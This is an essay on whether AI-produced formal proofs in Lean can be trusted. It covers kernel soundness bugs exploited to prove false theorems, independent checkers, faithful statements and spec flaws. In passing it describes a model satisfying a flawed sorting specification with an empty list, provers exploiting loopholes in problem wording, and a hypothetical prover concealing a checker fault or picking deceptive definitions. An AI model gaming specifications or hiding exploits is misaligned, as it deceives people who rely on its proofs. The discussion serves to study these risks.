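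Neither figure means much if the prover is searching for a proof of a false theorem that both checkers accept. The checkers are public, so a prover can run both on each attempt before it submits anything. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of passing, a million independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000). A capable prover would do better than trying at random. The risk then depends on whether such a proof exists and how hard it is to find.

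The Collatz proof shows that fooling both checkers can be easier than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. The official kernel failed to check one spot in the definition, so a prover could put almost anything there, including an expression chosen to exploit nanoda. Suppose it takes 100 hours to find a usable fault in each checker. Finding both takes about 200 hours, plus the time to combine them, because the work adds up rather than multiplying as the probabilities do.

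Faults don't always combine this way. Nanoda rejected the exploits based on stored comparisons because it works out the definition for itself, so it doesn't reproduce the official kernel's mistake. To get past Nanoda too, a prover would have needed a second fault that let that exact discrepancy through. Adding a checker therefore makes an attack harder, but nobody can measure how much harder without knowing which faults remain.

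### The Lean Kernel Arena

More checkers would help if they failed on different proofs. Lean's developers (2026) argued in June that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that would go unnoticed with only one. A public website, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs different checkers on the same set of valid and invalid proofs (Breitner, 2026).

By 28 November the site listed 36 checkers, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones. Nanoda and Lean4Lean also rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Running several checkers takes little computing time, since the official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check Mathlib and the fastest checker takes about one minute.

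The invalid proofs are largely based on past mistakes, so a perfect score means that a checker is free of the faults people have thought to test for. One contains the fault behind the Collatz proof, and the Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* credits Gopinathan and Kumar for it. Four months after the fix, one of the 36 checkers still accepted this proof. Another test is based on an old nanoda fault, described in *Test "nat-rec-rules"*. Nanoda was supposed to work out certain rules and compare them with the rules supplied in the proof, but it compared the supplied rules with themselves, so they always matched.

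The Arena's results also provide a rough test of whether checkers' errors are independent. Nine checkers wrongly accepted at least one invalid proof. Four of them, nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean-slow, accepted 2, 2, 3 and 4 of the 97 invalid proofs. If these errors were independent, the chance that all four would accept the same invalid proof would be at most 97 × (2 × 2 × 3 × 4) / 97⁴, or about one in 19,000, yet all four did accept one. This figure overstates how surprising the overlap is, because the four checkers were picked after seeing the results and because some invalid proofs are much harder to reject than others. But the second reason is also why the errors aren't independent, since programmers who write separate checkers for the same language find the same rules difficult.

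Some checkers also share code or a design. The Arena's page on Lean4Lean describes it as "not really an independent implementation", because Carneiro derived it directly from the official kernel. For this reason, it shared the fault that Kumar exploited. Another checker, sonanoda, is a modified copy of nanoda. A checker's origin does not reliably predict which faults it shares, though. The developers believe that Lean4Lean escaped the September fault that the official kernel shared with nanoda, even though nanoda is more independent of that kernel than Lean4Lean is.

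### Checkers with proofs of their own

A proof that the checker is correct would give more assurance than any set of tests, and Lean4Lean's main purpose is to make such a proof possible. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that people could state and prove theorems about the checker, and he has proved parts of it correct. The work exposed one soundness bug.

The proof is far from complete. According to the abstract of a January 2026 POPL talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, researchers don't yet completely understand the theory behind Lean's logic. They have an intended set-theoretic interpretation, but nobody has formalised the proof that the logic is sound under it.

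Researchers have got further with higher-order logic, which has fewer built-in features and underlies HOL Light and Isabelle's main version. They have a machine-checked proof that the logic is sound and that a kernel written in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, follows the logic's rules. Kumar, who worked in this area, mentioned on the Isabelle mailing list a prover called Milawa, which verifies itself and runs on a verified runtime, Jitawa. On the same list, Kubota pointed to John Harrison's work on using HOL Light to verify itself and to HOL Zero, a smaller system whose author offers a reward for finding a soundness flaw.

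A complete proof for Lean4Lean would rule out mistakes like the one in the Collatz case, where the program failed to apply one of its own rules. It would not by itself rule out the overflowing counter, because Lean4Lean runs on Lean's runtime and the proof depends on the runtime working correctly. To rule that out, researchers would have to verify the lower layers too, as the Milawa project did.

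Proving Lean4Lean correct is also circular if Lean's kernel checks the proof, because a fault in the kernel could let through a false correctness proof. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but it becomes a real concern if a far more capable AI writes the proof, which may well happen because such proofs are long and tedious. People could reduce the risk by checking the proof with several kernels, ideally in a different proof assistant with a different logic.

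### The case for a smaller kernel

Paulson thinks the Collatz case also holds a lesson about design. He opens his post about it on the Machine Logic blog, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, by saying that he isn't gloating. He notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that for all he knows someone will find a monstrous new one tomorrow.

The question in his title is a good one, because a kernel can't have faults in features it doesn't contain. Lean's kernel processes definitions of data types itself, including trees that contain lists of trees. In the HOL family of proof assistants, a program outside the kernel constructs such types from simpler ones and proves the properties that users need. The kernel checks these proofs like any others. If the program makes a mistake, the construction fails, which inconveniences users but doesn't give them a false theorem. Of the eight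 soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed between 22 July and 14 September, at least three involved how the kernel processes data types.

Lean's designers put more in the kernel for two reasons. Lean stores proofs so that independent programs can check them, and building every data type from scratch would make those proofs longer. Lean definitions can also be run as programs, and they would run badly if they unfolded into elaborate constructions. HOL Light only has to produce theorems, so it can avoid both problems. But it gives up a valuable safeguard, because a stranger needs a stored proof to check the work with a separate program.

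A small kernel would not have prevented the counter fault either. Lean's developers now require a recent version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

### Whether the faults will run out

Finding eight soundness bugs in under eight weeks could mean that the kernel has many more, or equally that people with powerful new tools quickly found and fixed the few old mistakes it contained.

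The Arena's tests show that version 4.28.0 of the official kernel already had both the fault in the Collatz case and the stored-comparison fault, which *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents. Lean has a new release about once a month, so both faults were probably present when the March search with Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing. One model's failure to find faults is therefore weak evidence that a better model will find none.

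A kernel is a short program that changes slowly, and the Arena's tests make it easy to notice if a change brings back an old fault. The developers have also added checks that block whole classes of attack. For example, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for each data type, which should keep many faults in that part of the program from allowing a proof of `False`, including faults nobody has found yet. The official kernel could go through a period when people often find faults and come out much stronger, as other heavily attacked programs have.

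Software testers sometimes estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered with a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose two teams search the kernel separately and each finds six faults. If they have four in common, the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9, of which the teams have found eight. If they have only one in common, the estimate is 36, with 25 still to find. Lean's release notes don't record how often people rediscover the same faults, so they can't be used for this calculation.

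Even a reassuring estimate would apply only to faults that present searchers can find. Developers can have each new model attack the checker before they rely on that model's proofs, but this works only if the model uses its full ability. A model could find a fault and conceal it for later use, so developers would need to search with several systems that don't share that aim.

People can also keep a formal proof and check it again, which they can't do with an argument they only hear. When the developers repaired the kernel in July, anyone could run old proofs through the new version, and the official kernel still accepts Mathlib after all the repairs. A false proof has to get past today's checkers and every later one that people try on it. Rechecking protects a mathematical library well, since mathematicians can withdraw a theorem. It helps less once someone has acted on the theorem, for instance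 by releasing software that depends on it.

Soundness bugs have done little damage so far. In a mailing-list discussion, Paulson wrote that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. He wrote this long before anyone used AI to attack kernels. Even a perfect kernel would accept proofs with the problems he listed.

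## Whether people can tell what has been proved

Anyone who trusts the kernel still has to read the statement, and the argument that a simple checker is enough depends on people being able to do this well. `IsEven` takes a few seconds to read, but a famous conjecture can rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Some of Lean's conventions also differ from those taught in school.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

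With Mathlib loaded, Lean accepts both of these theorems.

```lean
theorem difference_zero : ∃ a b : Nat, a - b = 0 ∧ a ≠ b := ⟨3, 5, by decide⟩

theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

According to `difference_zero`, two different natural numbers can have a difference of 0 (the symbol ∧ means "and"). According to `reciprocal_zero`, some real number has a reciprocal of 0. Both statements are true in Lean because subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and division by zero returns zero, so 1/0 is 0. Both would be false under the usual textbook definitions.

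A Lean function must return something for every input of the right type. Where a textbook leaves a value undefined, Lean's library Mathlib uses an arbitrary one, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) calls a junk value. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle all set 1/0 to 0. This doesn't lead to contradictions, because the laws people use come with conditions. Mathlib's theorem that *x*/*x* = 1, for example, requires *x* to be nonzero.

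A formal statement can be wrong because its author overlooked a corner case. Legendre's conjecture is that there is a prime between *n*² and (*n* + 1)² for every positive whole number *n*. An author might write "for every natural number *n*", which in Lean includes 0. The statement then requires a prime between 0 and 1, so a prover could disprove it in a line or two without resolving the real conjecture.

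Some assumptions are easy to overlook because they appear elsewhere in the file. A Lean user can declare shared assumptions above a theorem, and Lean can add them to the theorem's statement without repeating them in its text. Rute mentions contradictory assumptions of this kind as a simple way to make a worthless proof look believable. Lean can print the full statement with every assumption included, and this is the version to read.

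### The Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ. For a complex number *s* with real part greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The values of *s* at which ζ(*s*) = 0, called its zeros, control how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis is that all of them have real part ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathlib's definition amounts to this:

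```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis begins with an arbitrary complex number *s* and assumes that ζ(*s*) = 0. The next clause excludes the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without this clause the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and −2 doesn't have real part ½. The formula for these zeros is −2 × (*n* + 1) because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Using −2 × *n* would also have excluded *s* = 0, which would have done no harm because ζ(0) is −½.

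In the conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, the fraction would equal 0 if 1 and 2 were natural numbers, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. Here `s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats 1 and 2 as real numbers too. A mathematician who had never used Lean would read the line correctly without knowing that there was anything to check.

Loeffler first announced the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis without the clause `s ≠ 1`, which led to what he and Stoll describe as a somewhat embarrassing episode. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that although ζ(1) doesn't exist in ordinary mathematics, Lean's version of the function has to return a value there. If that value were 0, then *s* = 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis would be trivially false.

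Nobody had chosen the value. Mathlib builds ζ in three steps. It starts with a function Λ₀, defined by an integral. It then sets

Λ(*s*) = Λ₀(*s*) − 1/*s* − 1/(1 − *s*),

and finally multiplies Λ(*s*) by π^(*s*/2)/Γ(*s*/2), where Γ is the Gamma function, with a correction at *s* = 0. At *s* = 1 the last term of Λ is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that Mathlib's ζ(1) is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. They also gave a formal proof that it isn't 0, so the original statement had been equivalent to the real hypothesis after all.

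This was luck, since the original sentence had looked right to a number theorist who wrote the definitions himself. To find the problem, a reader had to know that Lean gives ζ(1) a value and then wonder what that value was.

Reading all the underlying definitions would be a large job. The integral in Λ₀ uses Jacobi's theta function, an infinite sum of exponentials, and everything depends on Mathlib's definitions of complex powers, integrals, limits and the real numbers. Loeffler and Stoll needed about 4,200 lines of code for the theta functions and for extending ζ and its relatives to the whole plane.

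A reader doesn't need to know how Mathlib constructs `riemannZeta`. The zeta function is the only function that equals the infinite sum when the real part of *s* is greater than 1 and is differentiable, in the sense used for complex numbers, everywhere except at 1. Mathlib has proofs that `riemannZeta` has both properties. Anyone who reads and accepts those two theorem statements knows that `riemannZeta` is the right function everywhere except at *s* = 1, which the hypothesis excludes.

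The reader still depends on the definitions of "differentiable", "infinite sum" and "complex number". These are much safer than a new definition, because many other theorems use them and a serious mistake in them would probably have made some of those theorems impossible to prove.

### A Lean proof that doesn't match its paper

People often want to know whether a written argument is correct, as well as whether the theorem is true. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) offered both a written proof and a formalisation in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean code is not a check on the written proof, though it was natural to take it as one.

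Bastounis and colleagues point out that autoformalisation, an AI's translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, can refer to two tasks. In the first, the AI starts with a formal statement that is already faithful and uses a written proof as a guide to producing a formal one. It succeeds if Lean accepts the result without `sorry` or extra axioms. In the second, the AI must translate a whole text, preserving the meaning of every definition, theorem and proof. They consider the second task much harder, and only such a translation could show that the written argument is correct.

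Their small example is the theorem that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, although *p*(0) is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but this is no evidence that the argument they had supplied was correct.

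An AI that translates a written proof into Lean revises its formal version until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the two. If the written proof has a mistake, a faithful translation will never pass, so the AI has to depart from the text to succeed.

The same kind of mismatch appears in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂*y*₁ + ∂φ/∂*y*₂ = *F*

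on a square whose opposite edges are joined. It bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution φ using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5.

The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it adds up waves differently. Both proofs split *F* into waves with frequencies *k* and solve the equation for each wave by dividing by a number that depends on *k*. That number can be as small as a constant times 1/(1 + |*k*|), so dividing by it can make the wave larger by a factor proportional to 1 + |*k*|. Taking *m* derivatives of the solution can contribute another *m* factors of |*k*|. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the terms of the sum still shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³. The sum is then finite, since any power above 2 is enough on a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like a fourth power,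 which requires one more derivative.

The other mismatch affects both the method and the result. To show that two solutions of the equations must be the same, the paper bounds how much the pressure contributes near the edge of a large region. This bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean proof uses different inequalities, so its bound also depends on how rapidly that difference changes from place to place. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at "almost every" moment.

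GPT-6 Astra agreed with Bastounis and colleagues about both mismatches after about three minutes on each. This adds little evidence, because they had told the model beforehand that those passages concerned them. The two versions, which they print side by side, are better evidence.

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, which the team noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking. The company told reporters that its models may have found two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). This explanation is plausible, but it would still mean that Lean has checked one proof while people are trying to read the other.

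The findings therefore weaken the case that the written paper is correct. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 with *m* + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code in support and has to check the paper's own argument. Bastounis and colleagues say they aren't claiming the paper is wrong.

They don't weaken the case for the Lean theorem, because its proof needs only the lemmas in the Lean code, and the weaker version of Lemma 8.6 was evidently strong enough. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and Hansen told Hindustan Times he thinks it reflects a real solution. Their comparison of lemmas doesn't test whether the theorem's statement is faithful.

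They considered having an AI translate the Lean proof back into English. Someone would then have to check that the new English text matched the Lean code. But the translation would be more useful than they allow for readers who want to understand why the theorem is true and don't care about the original paper. Readers could study it knowing that the Lean proof is valid, though the translation might contain mistakes.

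### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI could ever translate all mathematical text faithfully. Imagine a textbook author who picks a polynomial *p* and defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which the equation

*p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. The author sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

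The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, the remark refers to a number, *N*, that doesn't exist. In that case, Bastounis and colleagues say, a faithful translator must refuse to translate it. Lean doesn't enforce this, because Mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore give *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean would accept the theorem.

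Bastounis and colleagues prove that if *k* is at least 9, no algorithm can determine for every polynomial whether *N* exists, even with an oracle that reports whether any given program halts. For a single *n*, the oracle would be enough, because a program can search for a solution and stop when it finds one, and the oracle can report whether it will ever stop. But showing that *N* doesn't exist requires knowing that the search succeeds for every one of infinitely many values of *n*. By adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, they construct harder and harder problems, without limit. This is the basis for their claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

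The mathematics gives little reason for pessimism about any particular statement. The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every polynomial in an infinite list, but the answer for one polynomial may be obvious. In their example, *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, and *N* doesn't exist because *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution. Similarly, people can still prove that a particular program halts despite Turing's result about halting. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't depend on an open question of this kind, because mathematicians know that the zeta function exists.

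A translator could also write, "Suppose that for some *n* the equation has no solution, and let *N* be the smallest such *n*," an option that Bastounis and colleagues don't allow for. This keeps the author's assumption visible to readers, and the translator doesn't have to find out whether it is true. A careful human translator would probably do the same. In practice, an AI might hide the assumption behind a junk value because that makes the proof easier.

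### Meta's 26 textbooks

Actual mistranslations are better evidence of this risk than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Its researchers claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, one of several Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, couldn't find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0 per cent. Another, Brian Nugent, looked at the algebraic geometry book and concluded that the AI had proved what was already in Mathlib and failed at everything else.

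These are informal judgements by critics, each about one book, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection. Translating a textbook, where each definition depends on earlier ones, is also much harder than writing one self-contained statement. But the gap between 56 per cent and 0 is too large to explain by differences of taste. Lean had accepted all 45,000 declarations, and Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

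### Faithful statements of the wrong question

A formal statement can match the official wording of a problem and still miss what people wanted to know. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Its official description, by Charles Fefferman, gives several ways to solve it, and option C allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's system used this option and constructed a very particular force that makes the equations break down.

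Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no external force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem for the equations is not. Three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without an external force. But Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach, said allowing one made complete sense because all fluids we know of are under some force.

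Human experts wrote option C and published it 26 years earlier, so it would be unfair to call this a translation error. But for most of that time nobody could exploit it. A more capable prover is more likely to find the easiest way to satisfy a problem's wording, even one that the problem's writers would have excluded if they had thought of it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper that claims a breakdown without any outside force. Soon afterwards, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside Alpöge and Buckmaster's team had yet said they had checked that the formal statement matches the real problem.

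OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the basis of particle physics, led to a dispute over the word "existence". In October the company announced a proof that the theory exists, which it called part of another Clay problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the proof establishes only "weak existence", which the official description excludes unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. If the post is right, the Lean proof could be flawless and the announcement still misleading. A physicist could tell by comparing the formal statement with the official description, but someone who read only the headline could not.

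### Writing the statement first

The simplest protection is for people to write the formal statement before the prover starts. They may still make mistakes, but they won't choose them to make the proof easier.

Rute wants the Lean community to publish challenge files for open problems, containing the trusted statements that comparator needs. Many people would have reason to inspect a shared file, and they could do so before anyone had a result to defend. Elliot Glazer, another participant in the discussion, suggested a website where anyone could paste in a proof of `RiemannHypothesis` and find out whether it passed. He thought that statement had already been thoroughly scrutinised.

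Most open problems haven't had that much attention, and they often need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. Joseph Myers noted that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of supporting code that was not yet in Mathlib. A mistake in this code could change the meaning of every problem that uses it.

Challenge files help less with ordinary research. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow distinguished a famous conjecture from a lemma in a preprint. For the lemma, he said, an average referee would find it very hard to make sure that the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the paper, even if the author is honest and cooperative. He suggested setting this problem aside for now. The best advice Glazer could think of for such a referee was to consult a Lean expert.

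People can also ask an AI to try to prove or disprove a statement before they rely on it. If the AI quickly settles a conjecture that experts have failed to resolve for decades, the statement may contain a mistake, and the short proof will usually show where. For the faulty version of Legendre's conjecture, the proof would show that the statement fails at *n* = 0. This check is less useful if the mistake makes the problem only somewhat easier, because the proof may then be long and look like a real achievement. Loeffler and Stoll worried that mathematicians might believe an AI had settled a conjecture when it had settled an easier statement that looked similar.

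### Testing a definition

People can test a definition by proving facts that should be true if it is right, much as programmers test a function by running it on inputs for which they know the answer.

```lean
example : IsEven 4 := ⟨2, rfl⟩
example : ¬ IsEven 3 := by
  rintro ⟨k, hk⟩
  omega
```

These lines prove that 4 is even and 3 is not. The faulty definition from earlier, `∃ k, n = k`, would pass the test for 4 but fail the one for 3. Tests therefore need to include cases the definition should exclude. To test the definition of an advanced concept, mathematicians would use standard examples and theorems. Mathlib has proofs that ζ(2) = π²/6 and that ζ satisfies Riemann's equation relating ζ(*s*) to ζ(1 − *s*), and it would be remarkable if a wrong definition had both properties.

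The tests can be hard to prove, because an AI can write the proofs while people read only the list of facts. But a list of separate facts can omit one that matters. Before anyone asked about *s* = 1, all the theorems about ζ could have been true while Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was false. A deceptive prover might choose a definition that passed every test people were likely to think of.

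A proof of equivalence is much stronger evidence than tests. If someone proves that a number satisfies `IsEven` exactly when it satisfies Mathlib's own definition, the two definitions agree on every number, including those nobody thought to test. Similarly, proving that a function has the two properties that identify the zeta function shows that it is the zeta function.

Equivalence proofs also make it useful for several people to formalise the same problem independently. In 2020 Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich wrote a Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis based on a different series, 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which equals (1 − 2^(1−*s*))ζ(*s*). The factor in front of ζ(*s*) has zeros with real part 1, so a statement that included them would be false. Loeffler and Stoll thought it would be interesting to prove that the two versions are equivalent, but had not attempted it. With such a proof,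 any mistake in one version would have to be matched by a mistake in the other with the same effect. This could happen if both groups misunderstood the original problem, but it is much less likely than a mistake by one of them.

### When the prover introduces new concepts

When the question is an old one, the amount people have to read to tell what has been proved doesn't depend on how capable the prover is. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the same length whether the proof has a thousand lines or 17 million. The prover may invent hundreds of concepts for its proof, including some that no human mathematician could understand, but people only need to read the ones that appear in the statement or in the definitions it depends on.

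Readers have more to understand if the theorem itself is about a new concept. Suppose an AI defines a "regular flow" and proves that every regular flow has some desirable property. To know what has been proved, readers must understand the definition of a regular flow and every definition it depends on. If the AI builds new definitions on older ones of its own, someone who wants to use its latest theorem may have to read them all. There may be no conventional definitions to compare them with, and people would know few examples to test them on.

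People can ask the AI for consequences in familiar terms. A theorem about regular flows, a newly defined concept, might imply something about the ordinary equations for water in a pipe. People could state that result themselves without reading the new definitions. But this works only for the consequences they think to ask about. If the important discovery is that regular flows are worth studying, people have to learn what they are, as with every new concept in mathematics.

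The number of statements may become a problem sooner. At a minute each, Meta's 45,000 declarations would take 750 hours to read, or about 19 working weeks, and a minute isn't long enough to notice something like the problem at *s* = 1. A more productive prover could write statements much faster than people can read them. People could read only the theorems they want to use and the definitions those depend on, but they would still have to read each one carefully.

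AI systems can reduce this work if they give people evidence they can check. A report from one AI that another's definitions look fine isn't very reassuring, as Meta's experience suggests. An AI that suspects a mistake can do better by proving an absurd consequence of the definition, such as that 3 is even. The kernel can check the proof, and anyone can see that the definition must be wrong. If no system finds such a consequence, people have only weaker evidence that the definition is right, because a mistake may have consequences that don't look absurd to them.

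## Whether a proof about a program holds of the running system

People who rely on a theorem about a program need a faithful statement, a valid proof, and a mathematical description of the program that matches what runs on their machine. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians need only the first two, because it is about numbers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that people don't need to understand an AI-designed system or the proof that it meets its specification. They only need to understand the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, have also argued for this view elsewhere. A more careful version adds that people must understand the formal definitions and how these map onto the implementation. This adds little for a function that sums two numbers, but for a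 medical device, most of the things that can go wrong are in the mapping.

### From the intention to the physical effect

Suppose engineers want to be sure that an insulin pump never gives a patient a dangerous dose. They specify a maximum dose per hour and prove that the pump's program never exceeds it. Six links connect the engineers' intention to what happens to the patient.

| Link | What must be true of the pump | What a proof can cover |
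|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | The hourly limit keeps this patient safe | Nothing directly; people have to judge |
| Specification to formal model | The model of the program never exceeds the limit | All of it; this is the usual theorem |
| Formal model to source code | The source code behaves like the model | All of it, if someone has defined the programming language formally |
| Source code to compiled code | The compiler preserves the program's behaviour | All of it, with a verified compiler or a proof about the compiled code |
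| Compiled code to hardware | The chip carries out each instruction as its manual describes | The chip's design, but not the individual chip |
| Hardware to physical effect | A command to deliver one unit delivers one unit | Only a model of the motor, the tube and the body |

If engineers write the program in Lean, the source code can also serve as the formal model, so they don't have to check that a separate model matches the code. But no proof can show that a specification says what people meant, because an intention written in a formal language is just another specification that people have to judge. Proofs also can't show that a model fits the physical system. Engineers can prove things about equations that describe a motor, but they have to measure the motor to find out whether the equations fit.

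Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so if perfect software had prevented 20 per cent of those failures, about 40 per cent of missions would still have failed.

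### A sorting program that returns nothing

Sorting a list of numbers is a standard student exercise, but it is easy to specify badly. Here is a first attempt in Lean.

```lean
def OutputInOrder (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

Suppose a specification requires that, for every input list `xs`, no number in the output `f xs` is larger than a number after it. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and the proof takes one line.

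```lean
theorem empty_passes : OutputInOrder (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other, so each number must appear equally often in both. If the specification only required the same numbers to appear in both lists, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. With `Perm`, exactly one output is correct for each input.

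An AI has exploited a mistake in a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on "vericoding", writing a program and a proof that it meets a given formal specification. One task was to sort a list and remove repeats. The specification required that a number be in the output exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the output. An empty output meets this condition for any input, because no number is in the output and none occurs in it once. One model returned the empty list and proved that this met the specification. The task file contained a sample input whose correct output has six numbers, so testing the program on that input would have exposed the mistake.

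### What the repaired specification leaves open

`Sorts` specifies which list a program returns but not how long the program takes. A program could satisfy it by trying arrangements of the input one by one until it found one in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 77 years to go through them all. The program could also run out of memory and return nothing, even though the proof shows that the function's value is the sorted list.

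The numbers might be secret, such as salaries. An ordinary Lean function can only return a value, so the type of `f` stops it from openly sending the list over a network. A program in C could meet a similar specification and send the list anyway. Even the Lean function may take longer on some lists than on others, so someone who can time it may learn something about the numbers.

People can add requirements for all of these if they think of them. For example, they can prove that a program makes at most a certain number of comparisons, or that it runs the same instructions for any two lists of the same length. But a limit on comparisons doesn't set a limit in seconds, and a chip can take longer to run the same instruction on one occasion than on another.

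In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system wrote programs with proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for 100 competition problems of medium difficulty, and produced verified solutions to 52. The researchers compiled these to Python and ran the competition's own tests. Six passed, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, which the proofs were meant to rule out. Python is slow, so some of the 44 might have finished in time in another language. But many competition problems have an obvious solution that is far too slow, and a specification that covers only the output doesn't rule it out.

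### Faults in verified software

In early 2026, AI agents converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved properties of the result, called lean-zip. In a March talk titled *Lean*, De Moura (2026) described the code as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

One of the main theorems is that if lean-zip compresses less than a gigabyte of data and then decompresses it, the original data comes back. On its own, this is nearly as weak as the first sorting specification, because a compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would satisfy it. Other proofs about lean-zip cover the compression method itself. But the round-trip theorem applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed, so it doesn't cover the other data an attacker would send.

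*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had Claude attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, in case signs that the code was verified made Claude give up. Over about 19 hours, 16 copies of a testing program ran the code 105,823,818 times on generated inputs. The audit found two faults.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved any theorems about. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program crash.

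The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, but it calculated the sum in a 64-bit register, where a large total wraps round to a small one. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it reserved only 23 bytes, then copied in as much data as the file supplied. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. Every version of Lean until then had this fault, and the proofs about lean-zip assumed the runtime worked.

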